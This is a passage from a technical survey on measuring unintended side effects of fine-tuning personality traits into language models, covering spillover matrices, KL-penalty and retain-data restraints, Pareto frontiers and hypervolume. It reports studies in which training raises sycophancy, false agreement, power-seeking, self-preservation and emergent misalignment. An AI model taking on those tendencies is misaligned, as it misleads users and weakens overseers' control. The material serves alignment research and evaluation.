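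The cold-style models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained are a control of this kind. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions. Because the cold models mostly kept their accuracy, common drift explains little of the warm models' lost accuracy, but it may explain most of the wrongful apologies in *Persona Cartography*. The share due to common drift therefore has to be measured separately for each pipeline and side effect.

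A small remainder after subtraction may be noise. Kaplan had every model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which differ only by chance. On a test of whether a model turns down power and resources it doesn't need, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Extra wordings of the same question help less, because a model tends to answer them alike.

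A large matrix also creates a multiple-comparisons problem. With 24 traits there are 552 cells off the diagonal, and even if nothing had changed, a test at the 5% level would flag about 28 of them. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. To guard against chance results, they highlight harmful effects that were positive in all three models. Chance alone would produce that pattern in one cell out of eight, so the size of the effects matters as well as whether the models agree.

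The total change still matters, because users experience all of it, regardless of cause. The split helps the developer decide what to fix. If the study assistant's refusals weaken just as much after neutral training, rewriting the agreeable conversations will not help, and the developer should look at the learning rate, the teacher model or the retain data. If they weaken only after agreeableness training, the developer should start with the conversations.

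### Traits and questions that overlap

Some spillover follows from the definitions of the traits. Power-seeking and self-preservation are related ideas, so a model could hardly learn one without also changing on the other. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they count such pairs the same way as surprising ones, such as cooperation and punitiveness.

Scoring rules can also create overlap between traits. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to adjust five traits of a tool-using Qwen model without fine-tuning, by adding a direction for each trait to the model's internal activations. A run scored 1 for autonomy if the model never asked the user for help, and 1 for deference if it asked at least once. The two scores always add up to 1, so any gain in autonomy is an equal loss of deference.

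Yap concludes that all five directions mainly changed a single tendency, whether the model acts independently or defers to the user. The overlapping scores make that result more likely, but they don't fully explain it. Even the direction meant to increase deference made the model ask for help less and act on its own more. The same change appeared whichever trait was the target, which resembles common drift.

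Overlap can also hide in individual questions. Suppose a test of agreeableness includes a pupil who proudly shows the assistant an essay full of mistakes. The answer written to show high agreeableness praises the essay, and the one written to show low agreeableness lists the mistakes. That question measures sycophancy as much as agreeableness. If it is in the training set, it teaches both. Hunter and colleagues used a filter with five stages to reduce this problem:

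1. They checked that the judges gave no score to answers that were clearly irrelevant to the trait.
2. They scored every reference answer on every other trait as well as its own.
3. They removed questions whose high and low answers also differed by more than a set threshold on more than one unintended trait.
4. A model rewrote the removed questions, and they kept the version with the least overlap.
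5. They generated new questions, modeled on the ones that had passed, until each set was back to its full size.

The second stage is useful even on its own because it happens before training. If the agreeable answers in a training set already score much higher on sycophancy than their counterparts, a later rise in sycophancy comes partly from the model learning those answers. The developer can fix this by improving the data, without tuning λ.

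The third stage removes a question only if it overlaps with more than one unintended trait, so the essay question would be kept if sycophancy were its only overlap. Hunter and colleagues accept that their data never isolates a single trait, so they can't say how much spillover comes from the way models learn and how much was already in the examples.

A stricter filter that removed every question in which agreeableness and honesty conflict would leave only situations where an assistant can easily be both, such as greeting a pupil or explaining a correct answer. A model trained only on those questions would get no training in staying honest under pressure, and a test limited to them would miss the errors that worried the developer. It seems better to filter the questions that measure uptake and to measure sycophancy with a separate set in which the pupils are wrong.

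The matrix itself can reveal which columns partly repeat each other. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average spillover and then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that rise and fall together, to the 19 traits closest to human personality. They found three groups in all three models:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking and sycophancy, among others
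- agreeableness and caring about the user, with punitiveness and spitefulness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

Agreeableness and caring about the user moved together so closely that treating them as separate side effects would nearly count one change twice. Self-preservation did not fit well into any group, but benign training raised it more often than any other concerning trait. A suite that kept one trait from each group would have missed these increases.

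### Change that matches human personality

Traits are also correlated in people. For instance, those who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on narcissism, with a correlation of about −0.40. If models have learned such patterns from human writing, training one trait should also shift the traits correlated with it, and a developer might reasonably regard those shifts as part of the trait rather than as a side effect.

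Hunter and colleagues tested how well correlations between human traits predict spillover. They matched their traits to the nearest human ones, listed the known correlations, and had Claude Opus 5.5 expand the list into a full matrix of predictions. The predictions correlated with the measured spillover at about 0.32, and at 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human evidence. Spillover in the three models correlated at about 0.69 from one model to another, so the human-based predictions captured roughly half of what was predictable, and less than common drift did. The matching may explain some of the shortfall, since several of the traits, such as claiming to be sentient, have no clear human counterpart.

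Some predictions based on human data were far off. Training for cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to help with harm, the opposite of what was predicted. Spitefulness is associated with narcissism and power-seeking in people, and training models for spitefulness did raise power-seeking by 0.43, but training for narcissism left spitefulness almost unchanged (−0.05).

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) found a similar mismatch within the Big Five when they steered the internal activity of 13 models instead of fine-tuning them. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. In the models, only 46% of the relationships they checked had the expected signs, and no model showed the whole pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were linked as expected in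 ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness were linked as expected in only one.

Blas and colleagues also give each model a leakage score, which they describe as the average movement of other traits per unit of movement in the target. But they calculate it from correlations, which measure how consistently two traits move together, not how far. If openness always rises by 0.02 points for every 2 points that agreeableness rises, the two are perfectly correlated, even though the change in openness is too small to notice. A spillover matrix should therefore report differences in scores, as Hunter and colleagues do.

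A change could match human psychology perfectly and still be a side effect. Human correlations compare different people at one time. Fine-tuning is more like making one person more agreeable, and the correlations do not show what else would change in that person. A change that is typical of people can also do harm, as when a model tells a pupil that 7 times 8 is 54, as a kind person might. Ibrahim and colleagues expected warmth training to reduce accuracy because people who want to seem warm soften hard truths and tell white lies.

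It is more useful to distinguish changes the developer wants from those the developer doesn't. If the study assistant becomes more caring as well as more agreeable, that may be welcome, and a penalty that prevented it would not be an improvement. The developer should decide before training which untargeted changes would be welcome, harmful or unimportant, because almost any change can be explained afterward as part of the personality. The matrix should include all of these changes, even the welcome ones. Human correlations are still useful for choosing which traits to test first, as long as the suite also covers traits that would not be predicted from them, such as self-preservation.

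## Turning a sweep into a Pareto frontier: a worked example

After the sweep, the study assistant's developer has a set of measurements for each run: the gain in agreeableness, the rise in false agreement, the share of incoherent replies and perhaps dozens of changes in other traits. The developer can discard some runs immediately because another run is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This doesn't require deciding how much additional false agreement to accept for a more agreeable assistant.

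Researchers say that the better run *dominates* the worse one. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, define this for measures written as costs, so that lower is always better. Run A dominates run B if

c_k(A) ≤ c_k(B) for every measure k, and c_l(A) < c_l(B) for at least one measure l

The Pareto frontier consists of the runs that no other run dominates. Suppose one run raises agreeableness by 20 points and false agreement by 4, a second raises them by 20 and 6, and a third by 35 and 9. The first dominates the second because it gains as much agreeableness with less false agreement. Neither the first nor the third dominates the other, so both stay on the frontier, and the developer has to choose between them.

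### Thirteen runs on bad medical advice

The most complete published sweep of both settings concerns emergent misalignment rather than an ordinary personality trait. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice with five values of λ and with four amounts of added retain data, chosen either at random or by the perplexity-gap method described earlier. They published the rates below. The frontiers, hypervolumes, pass results and error estimates that follow are new calculations from those rates. All figures are percentages of answers.

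| Setting | Harmful answers to medical questions (uptake) | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 51.73 | 19.75 | 11.21 |
| λ = 0.01 | 53.43 | 15.38 | 4.25 |
| λ = 0.03 | 52.53 | 10.25 | 2.88 |
| λ = 0.1 | 35.77 | 1.58 | 0.54 |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.60 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| λ = 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 1% random data | 51.57 | 12.67 | 12.42 |
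| 5% random data | 52.00 | 4.42 | 13.33 |
| 20% random data | 51.27 | 3.13 | 28.30 |
| 50% random data | 50.80 | 0.52 | 29.57 |
| 1% selected data | 51.00 | 11.79 | 11.50 |
| 5% selected data | 52.35 | 1.48 | 10.62 |
| 20% selected data | 50.57 | 0.46 | 14.20 |
| 50% selected data | 51.10 | 0.08 | 12.07 |

Before training, the model gave harmful answers to only 0.23% of medical questions, so the rate after training nearly equals the uptake.

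We first compare the settings on uptake and general misalignment alone. Adding 50% random data dominates λ = 0.1 because it gave more uptake (50.80 against 35.77) and less general misalignment (0.52 against 1.58). Likewise, λ = 0.3 dominates λ = 1.0 because both removed all general misalignment, but the stronger penalty reduced uptake further.

Five runs remain after all these comparisons: λ = 0.3, 50% selected data, 5% selected data, λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.01. No random-data run remains, because each is dominated by one of the two selected-data runs on the frontier.

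The run with λ = 0.01 is on the frontier because it has the highest uptake of any run, including plain fine-tuning. Its uptake is probably higher than plain fine-tuning's because it gave fewer incoherent answers, which can't count as harmful, and not because a weak penalty helps a model learn bad advice. The judge rated 27% of its medical answers as incoherent, compared with 32% after plain fine-tuning. Among coherent answers alone, the harmful share was about 73% with the penalty and 76% without it.

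Adding incoherence as a third measure puts λ = 0.1 on the frontier. The run with 50% random data was far less coherent (29.57% incoherence against 0.54%), so neither run now dominates the other. The five runs already on the frontier stay there, because adding a measure can remove a run only if another run ties with it exactly on all the old measures. The random-data runs stay off the frontier because selected data still beats them on all three measures.

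The frontier therefore tends to grow with the number of measures. If the scores of two runs were unrelated across measures, the first would dominate the second one time in four with two measures, one time in eight with three, and about one time in 17 million with 24. A developer who put every trait from a spillover matrix on its own axis would find nearly every run on the frontier and learn little. Picking a few measures before the sweep and reporting the rest beside them works better.

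A frontier also includes only the settings someone tried, and plain fine-tuning might have produced a better run with more tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for such runs by changing the learning schedule on one narrow data set. They found no strong run with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss, so changing the schedule alone probably would not have improved this frontier much.

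### Reducing a curve to one number

Researchers often compare whole methods by their *hypervolume*. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines this as the size of the region that a set of runs dominates, up to a chosen *reference point*, which is a result bad enough to score zero. With two measures, each run covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

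For the medical runs, the vertical axis is uptake and the horizontal axis is the reduction in general misalignment from the 19.75% of plain fine-tuning. The reference point is the origin, which represents a model that has learned no bad advice but is as misaligned in general as the plain fine-tuned model. The run with λ = 0.1 has an uptake of 35.77 and reduces misalignment by 18.17 points, so it covers a rectangle of 18.17 × 35.77, or about 650. The rectangles from different runs overlap, and cutting the whole region into vertical slices, with the highest uptake available in each slice as its height, avoids counting the overlaps twice.

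| Reduction in general misalignment | Highest uptake available | Run | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.37 | 53.43 | λ = 0.01 | 233.5 |
| 4.37 to 9.50 | 52.53 | λ = 0.03 | 269.5 |
| 9.50 to 18.17 | 35.77 | λ = 0.1 | 310.1 |
| 18.17 to 19.75 | 6.60 | λ = 0.3 | 10.4 |

The areas add up to about 824 for the KL penalty, 996 for mixing in random data, and 1,028 for mixing in selected data. Mixing in data does better here, although Azarbal and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they computed the KL penalty on separate alignment data.

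A restraint that kept the uptake of plain fine-tuning and removed all general misalignment would score 19.75 × 51.73, or 1,022. Selected data scores slightly more because its best run had 0.6 points more uptake than the plain run, a difference that could easily be noise. Kaczér and colleagues also tested selected data with the refusals left in, which scores 1,035, and tested retain answers written by the original model, which score 1,031. These differences are too small to show which kind of data is best.

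If one set of runs dominates another, its hypervolume is always larger, which is the main reason researchers trust the measure. However, a set with a larger hypervolume does not always dominate the other. Random data has a larger hypervolume than the KL penalty, but no random-data run dominates λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.3. Feurer and colleagues found the same when they compared 200 settings each of a random forest and a linear model. The random forest had a clearly larger hypervolume, but some of the linear models were not dominated.

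According to Guerreiro and colleagues, rescaling an axis does not change which set ranks higher, so a developer can write rates as either percentages or fractions. The logit-z scale described earlier can change the ranking because it stretches the ends of the range more than the middle. On that scale, reducing general misalignment from 0.52% to 0.08% would count for much more than it does here.

### The reference point and the grid

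The reference point can change the size of the gap between methods, and sometimes their ranking. The table shows the hypervolume of the same runs for five reference points. The last two rows include incoherence as a third axis, so their values are volumes rather than areas.

| Reference point | KL penalty | Random data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment 19.75%, uptake 0% | 824 | 996 | 1,028 |
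| Misalignment 100%, uptake 0% | 5,111 | 5,169 | 5,229 |
| Misalignment 19.75%, uptake 40% | 123 | 227 | 241 |
| As in the first row, incoherence 30% | 23,912 | 13,790 | 19,818 |
| As in the first row, incoherence 100% | 81,558 | 83,502 | 91,776 |

In the first row, the KL penalty scores 17% less than random data. When the reference is the worst possible misalignment, it scores only 1% less, because every run gets a large area just for being less than totally misaligned. Requiring at least 40% uptake widens the gap to 46%, because the runs with λ = 0.1 and above no longer count.

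With incoherence included, the ranking itself depends on the reference point. The KL penalty ranks first when the reference is 30%, just above the worst run, and last when it is 100%. A developer using a three-axis hypervolume should therefore set the reference to the worst result that would be acceptable in a product, and do so before seeing the scores.

A common rule, used in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), sets the reference by moving the worst value of each measure on the frontier outward by a tenth of the frontier's range. On the two-axis medical frontier, uptake runs from 6.60 to 53.43, so the rule puts the reference at an uptake of about 1.9. If Kaczér and colleagues had stopped their sweep at λ = 0.1, the lowest uptake on the frontier would have been 51.10 and the reference would have been about 50.9. The run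 with 50% random data, at 50.80, would then have scored zero. A method's credit for a good run should not depend on whether someone else tested a very strong penalty.

The hypervolume also depends on which settings the sweep includes. If the random-data sweep had stopped at 20%, its hypervolume would have been 863 instead of 996, only slightly above the KL penalty's. Leaving out just the 20% run would have lowered it by less than one unit, because the neighboring runs cover almost the same area.

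For the KL penalty, the largest gap is between λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.1, where uptake falls by 17 points and general misalignment by 9. A run at λ = 0.05 that landed halfway between them would raise the hypervolume to about 860. If the true curve ran straight between all the tested values, a very fine grid would raise the hypervolume to about 922. Even 922 is below the score for random data, so the coarse grid probably explains only part of the difference. Before comparing hypervolumes, a developer should add runs wherever neighboring points are far apart.

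### Setting a pass mark

A pass rule sets thresholds that a restraint must meet, instead of adding up area. In their tables, Kaczér and colleagues mark runs that reduce general misalignment by at least 90% and runs that keep at least 90% of the uptake from plain fine-tuning. Requiring both gives a demanding rule, which the table applies to all four of their data sets. These teach insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each cell gives the percentage reduction in general misalignment, then the percentage of uptake kept, with passes in bold.

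| Setting | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 73.1 / 101.7 | 7.1 / 97.2 | 22.1 / 103.3 | 25.3 / 99.2 |
| λ = 0.03 | 86.5 / 97.3 | 27.3 / 86.1 | 48.1 / 101.5 | 47.5 / 89.9 |
| λ = 0.1 | 90.5 / 49.8 | 88.3 / 40.5 | 92.0 / 69.1 | 92.2 / 39.0 |
| λ = 0.3 | 99.0 / 14.5 | 99.8 / 2.8 | 100.0 / 12.8 | 99.7 / 20.8 |
| 5% random data | 85.5 / 100.2 | **90.8 / 93.3** | 77.6 / 100.5 | **94.7 / 102.4** |
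| 50% random data | **94.8 / 101.1** | **97.5 / 95.3** | **97.4 / 98.2** | **98.6 / 97.3** |
| 5% selected data | **92.5 / 102.3** | **96.9 / 95.6** | **92.5 / 101.2** | **95.2 / 108.3** |
| 20% selected data | **92.8 / 103.5** | 97.2 / 89.9 | **97.7 / 97.8** | **97.6 / 100.4** |
| 50% selected data | **94.0 / 104.6** | **99.3 / 98.9** | **99.6 / 98.8** | **99.2 / 99.6** |

No value of λ passes on any data set (λ = 1.0, which the table omits, keeps less uptake than λ = 0.3). Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for their main comparison because it reduced misalignment by more than 90% and kept some of the narrow behavior (between 39% and 69%). Adding 5% selected data passes on all four data sets, but so does adding 50% random data, so under this rule selection mainly helps by saving training compute.

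Selection also has an advantage in coherence. If a run must also produce no more incoherent general answers than plain fine-tuning did, 5% selected data is the only setting in the three sweeps that still passes on every data set. The 50% random mixture fails this test on three of the four data sets, and the 50% selected mixture fails it on the medical one.

When results are judged against a pass mark, a very small difference can decide whether a mixture passes. The 20% selected mixture fails on legal advice because it kept only 89.9% of the uptake, though the smaller and larger mixtures both pass. The published rates for in-domain questions are mostly multiples of 1/3,000, which suggests that Kaczér and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of their 30 questions. If so, the 20% mixture would have passed with one more harmful answer among the 3,000.

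Relaxing the first requirement from 90% to 85% lets both λ = 0.03 and 5% random data pass on insecure code. Plain fine-tuning on this data set made only 4% of general answers misaligned, so a few answers can decide whether a setting meets the original 90% bar. The rate at λ = 0.03 corresponds to about 13 misaligned answers out of 2,400, and passing would have required no more than 9. A claim that no value of λ works should therefore include the margin by which each value failed.

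The best λ also differs between data sets. Choosing the λ that maximizes the smaller of the two percentages gives λ = 0.03 for code and security advice and λ = 0.1 for legal and medical advice. Maximizing their sum gives the same four choices. At λ = 0.03, general misalignment fell by 87% after training on code but by only 27% after training on legal advice, so a developer who tuned the penalty on code and reused it on legal advice would leave most of the misalignment in place.

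Model size also matters. On the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, adding 5% selected data passes only on code. On medical advice, it reduces general misalignment by 78%, compared with 93% in the smaller model. Adding 50% restores a pass on legal and medical advice but not on security, where the model keeps only 81% of its uptake.

### One run per setting

Each point in these sweeps comes from a single training run with random seed 0. With 3,000 answers per run, the 95% margin of error from the limited number of answers alone is about 2.5 points for the difference between two uptake rates near 50%. The 15-point gap between λ = 0.1 and 50% random data is far outside that margin. But the uptake rates of all the runs with added data are within 2 points of one another, so their order on that axis is uninformative.

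The true margins are wider because answers to the same question tend to be alike, and there were only 24 general and 30 medical questions. The rates also depend on the test questions. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test prompts substantially changed measured misalignment in the same two Qwen models.

Kaczér and colleagues report two different results for legal advice with λ = 0.1. Their main results give 2.21% general misalignment and 8.73% uptake, while their sweep gives 2.96% and 9.20%. They do not explain the difference. It could come from a second training run, or just from a new sample of answers, since the 0.75-point difference in misalignment is within the 95% margin of about 0.9 points. The first misalignment figure is a reduction of 91% and the second is a reduction of 88%, so on misalignment alone the run would pass with the first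 figure and fail with the second. Under the full pass rule it fails either way, because it lost most of its uptake.

Another mismatch affects the comparison between retain answers written by the original model and random data. The main results for the original model's answers are meant to show 5% added data, but for the 7-billion-parameter model they match the 20% runs in the sweep. On medical advice, they therefore report 12.7% incoherence instead of 9.2%. That is close to the 13.3% for 5% random data, so using the model's own answers appears to hardly help coherence, but with 5% of each, it lowers incoherence by about 4 percentage points relative to random data.

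### Why noisy frontiers look too good

A run is more likely to land on the frontier if its measurement errors are favorable, so random errors don't cancel out there. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of the study assistant with identical settings, and each has a true agreeableness gain of 20 points. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest measured gain will be about 23 points on average. If the noise in measured false agreement is independent, about three of the ten copies will form a frontier on average. Those copies will seem to trade agreeableness for honesty, although they are all equally agreeable and honest.

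Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, describes three errors that noise can cause. It can push a good run off the frontier, put a bad run onto it, or lead a user to pick the wrong run from an otherwise correct frontier. The usual summary scores hide these errors. In one of Branke's examples, a standard score for which lower is better improved from 12.7 to 7.1 as noise increased, though the solutions stayed the same. Branke then had a simulated user choose from the noisy values and scored each choice by its true value. On this measure, more noise made the result slightly worse, from 13.0 to 13.4.

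The same bias affects a developer who adopts any change that appears to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change whose true effect is to lower a score by one point, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of one point. The change looks like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the measurement is on average 1.53 points too high. Trying many values of λ and keeping whichever looks best creates many opportunities for this mistake.

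### Seeds, bands and fresh questions

A *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. For the medical runs, a researcher would draw 24 questions at random from the 24 general questions, allowing repeats, and draw 30 from the 30 medical questions in the same way. The researcher would then use the same drawn questions to recalculate every run's rates and the frontier. Repeating this a thousand times, with a new draw each time, shows how often each run is on the frontier and how much the curve varies.

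This procedure treats the trained models as fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a bootstrap over questions can't show how the result would change with another training run, and adds a separate term for variation between seeds. If the questions contribute a standard error of 1.5 points and retraining contributes 2, the combined figure is

√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points

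For settings trained with only one seed, the researchers used the seed term from settings with several. A sweep on a small budget could do the same by repeating a few settings with different seeds, ideally including one weak and one strong restraint in case the variation differs between them. Kaczér and colleagues repeated runs with different seeds only for harmless tasks, so their paper doesn't provide a suitable figure. Based on their estimate of training time, repeating all 13 restrained medical runs with three seeds would take about 31 GPU-hours.

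With several seeds, each seed gives a frontier of its own. Averaging the frontiers point by point is awkward because different settings may be on each one. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) instead asks, for each possible combination of scores, what share of the seeds reached it or did better:

α(y) = (number of seeds whose frontier matches or beats y) / (number of seeds)

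If two of three seeds contain a run with at least 50% uptake and at most 1% general misalignment, α is 2/3 for that combination. The boundary of the region that at least half the seeds reach serves as a typical frontier, and the boundaries for higher and lower shares form a band around it. With three seeds, the band can only show what one, two or all three achieved, so it is rough at best.

To deal with the bias from selection, the developer chooses the frontier runs on one set of questions and reports their scores on another. Feurer and colleagues tested for this bias in a search over settings for a random forest that predicts credit risk. As the search grew from 200 to 500 settings, the frontier's hypervolume on the selection data rose from 0.643 to 0.656. On new data, some of the chosen models dominated others. With 500 settings, the hypervolume on new data was 0.638 counting only the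 best of them and 0.572 counting the worst, which was down from 0.606 with 200 settings.

They recommend reporting both the optimistic and the pessimistic figure. Dropping the runs that do badly on the new data would overstate the sweep's results, because a user who had only the first set of scores might have picked one of those runs. *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) measures a similar gap between the hypervolume estimated during the search and the hypervolume the same solutions achieve on new samples.

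Fresh questions are enough if the developer plans to release one particular trained assistant. They will show how good that assistant is, and any benefit it got from a lucky seed is a real advantage. But to claim that λ = 0.03 is a good setting, the developer has to train the model again with new seeds and leave the original run out of the average, since that run was chosen partly for its luck.

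## Does a method contain side effects or only weaken learning

If a KL penalty halves both the rise in the study assistant's false agreement and its gain in agreeableness, shorter training might have done the same. The penalty contains side effects only if false agreement falls by more than the weaker learning would explain. To judge that, the developer needs to know how much false agreement a model trained without the penalty shows at the same reduced level of agreeableness.

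### How a behavior spreads as a model learns it

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of relationship for unsafe advice and sycophancy. The training data for unsafe advice came from research on emergent misalignment, while sycophancy is closer to an ordinary personality trait. They trained five models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the training subject and on others, such as cooking and home repair. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sports.

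A judge model labeled each answer as showing the behavior, not showing it, or too broken to count. Each run therefore gives one rate for the training subject, p_in, and one for each other subject, p_out. Across runs with different training settings, the two rates roughly follow a straight line once both are on a probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The *probit* function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1, and 2.3% becomes about −2. The slope, β, measures how quickly the behavior spreads to the other subject as the model learns it in the training subject. The intercept, α, is the position in the other subject when the rate in the training subject is 50%. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time gives unsafe cooking advice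 31% of the time. When the medical rate rises to 84%, the cooking rate rises to 54%.

Each of the 14 lines in the main results pools runs from all five models and has an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 would mean that every run lay exactly on the line. The learning rates ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.01, so some runs learned almost nothing and others learned the behavior thoroughly. A high R² is easier to get over such a wide range.

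As a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than the held-out model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors, so the line can reveal a large departure from it but not a small one.

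### Settings that move a model along the line

Most training settings changed how far a model moved along the line without changing the line much. For Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. The slopes for different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also differed by at most 0.13. A developer who uses these settings to reduce unsafe cooking advice will mostly do so by reducing how much the model learns to give unsafe medical advice.

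The weight-decay result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even the strongest decay in the sweep, 0.1, could hardly have changed the slope. With 2,048 examples in batches of 16, a run takes 128 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that decay would shrink the weights by only about 0.1% over the whole run.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that, in the settings they tested, regularization generally can't limit spread without also limiting learning. But their sweep included neither a KL penalty nor retain data. A KL penalty uses the reference model's answers, and retain data provides examples of good answers to other questions. Weight decay and LoRA rank use neither kind of information, so we can't assume that a KL penalty or retain data would also leave the trade-off unchanged.

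Training only some of the layers did change the slope. The researchers trained three consecutive layers and froze the rest. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repair, the slope was 0.37 for the last three and 0.63 for the first three. For Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers also gave lower slopes than training every layer, by a median of 0.28.

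The reason is unclear. Steering a model's internal activity in the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, but the slope did not fall steadily with depth as it did in training.

Two exceptions matter when applying this to personality. For sycophancy, training the early layers and training the late layers gave nearly the same line, and the rate in other subjects was about equal to the rate in the training subject. A model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them just as much about sports, so training only the late layers did not keep the behavior within the training subject. The second exception is OLMo-3-7B, whose slope was 0.16 when it was trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine. The other four models had slopes of 0.39–0.66, so a line from one model can be badly wrong for another.

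Late-layer training can also limit spread that a developer wants. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. The slope was again lower for late layers, so improvement on the training task carried over less. If a developer wants the study assistant to be friendly in every subject, late-layer training might make it friendly mainly in the subjects it trained on.

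### What weaker learning alone would predict

The probit line can serve as a *null model* that predicts what would happen if a restraint only weakened learning. The medical sweep by Kaczér and colleagues, which concerns emergent misalignment, is a useful test case. The predictions below are new calculations from their published rates.

Plain fine-tuning produced harmful answers to 51.73% of medical questions and misaligned answers to 19.75% of general questions. On the probit scale, these rates are 0.043 and −0.851. A penalty of λ = 0.1 reduced the medical rate to 35.77%, or −0.365. Nobody has measured the slope for these runs, so take 0.6 as an illustration. It is within the range of 0.56–0.70 that Mukherjee and colleagues found between medicine and home repair with three judging methods. The prediction for general questions is then

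−0.851 + 0.6 × (−0.365 − 0.043) = −1.096

which converts back to about 14%. The measured rate was 1.58%. The table gives the same comparison for other settings, in percent.

| Setting | Harmful medical answers | Predicted general misalignment | Measured general misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.03 | 52.53 | 20.1 | 10.25 |
| λ = 0.1 | 35.77 | 13.7 | 1.58 |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.60 | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| 5% random retain data | 52.00 | 19.9 | 4.42 |
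| 5% selected retain data | 52.35 | 20.0 | 1.48 |

All five settings did better than weaker learning would predict. At λ = 0.1, general misalignment fell by about 18 points. By this calculation, weaker learning accounts for about 6 of those points and containment for the other 12.

The choice of slope matters little here. The steepest slope that Mukherjee and colleagues single out is 1.15, for OLMo-3-7B with only its first three layers trained, and it would still predict 9%. To predict 1.58%, the slope would have to be about 3.2. A line through the untrained and plainly fine-tuned versions of Kaczér and colleagues' own model has a slope of about 0.8 and predicts 12%. In the other three data sets, the measured rates at λ = 0.1 were also lower than predicted. A slope of 0.6 predicts 1.5% after training on insecure code, compared with a measured 0.4%, 16% after legal advice, compared with 3.0%,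 and 17% after security advice, compared with 2.0%.

The treatment of incoherent answers matters more. The judge rated 32% of the medical answers as incoherent after plain fine-tuning, but only 3.5% at λ = 0.1, and incoherent answers could not count as harmful. Among coherent answers, the harmful share fell from 76% to 37%, a much larger loss of learning than in the raw rates. The line then predicts general misalignment of about 8% among coherent answers, but the measured rate was 1.6%. When only coherent answers are counted, weaker learning explains about two thirds of the fall in general misalignment and containment about one third, which reverses the earlier proportions.

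The prediction drops to about 5% if the medical answers labeled incoherent were actually clear but bad advice, as some may have been. The penalty still seems to have contained some side effects, but the extent is uncertain.

Caution is also warranted because Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their lines between one kind of advice and another, while the general questions here are open-ended prompts, such as a user saying they are bored. The spread to such questions may have a different slope or may not follow a straight line. The two studies also use different medical data and different judges. Qwen2.5-7B appears in both, but the main lines pool it with four other models, and OLMo-3 shows how much one model can deviate. An error of 10 points, which is typical when predicting a new model, would account for most of the gap at λ = 0.1, though errors in the same direction in four data sets are less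 likely.

Rather than borrow a slope, a developer can estimate one by training the same model on the same data without a restraint, at perhaps five or six learning rates, and fitting a line to the results. Checkpoints and scaled adapters can add more points with little extra compute. For the study assistant, the line should relate agreeableness to false agreement, because the side effect is a change in another trait. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test that relationship, since their lines compare the same behavior across subjects. Average agreeableness scores don't need a probit scale, and a smooth curve through the unrestrained runs would work equally well.

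### Comparing runs at the same uptake

If two runs have nearly the same uptake, a developer can compare their side effects directly, without assuming a slope. A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the line may also have a higher intercept. To check their result about early and late layers, Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs whose rates in the training subject were within 2 percentage points of each other and whose other settings matched, apart from the learning rate. They chose the pairs before looking at the rates in other subjects, which kept them from favoring pairs that supported their conclusion.

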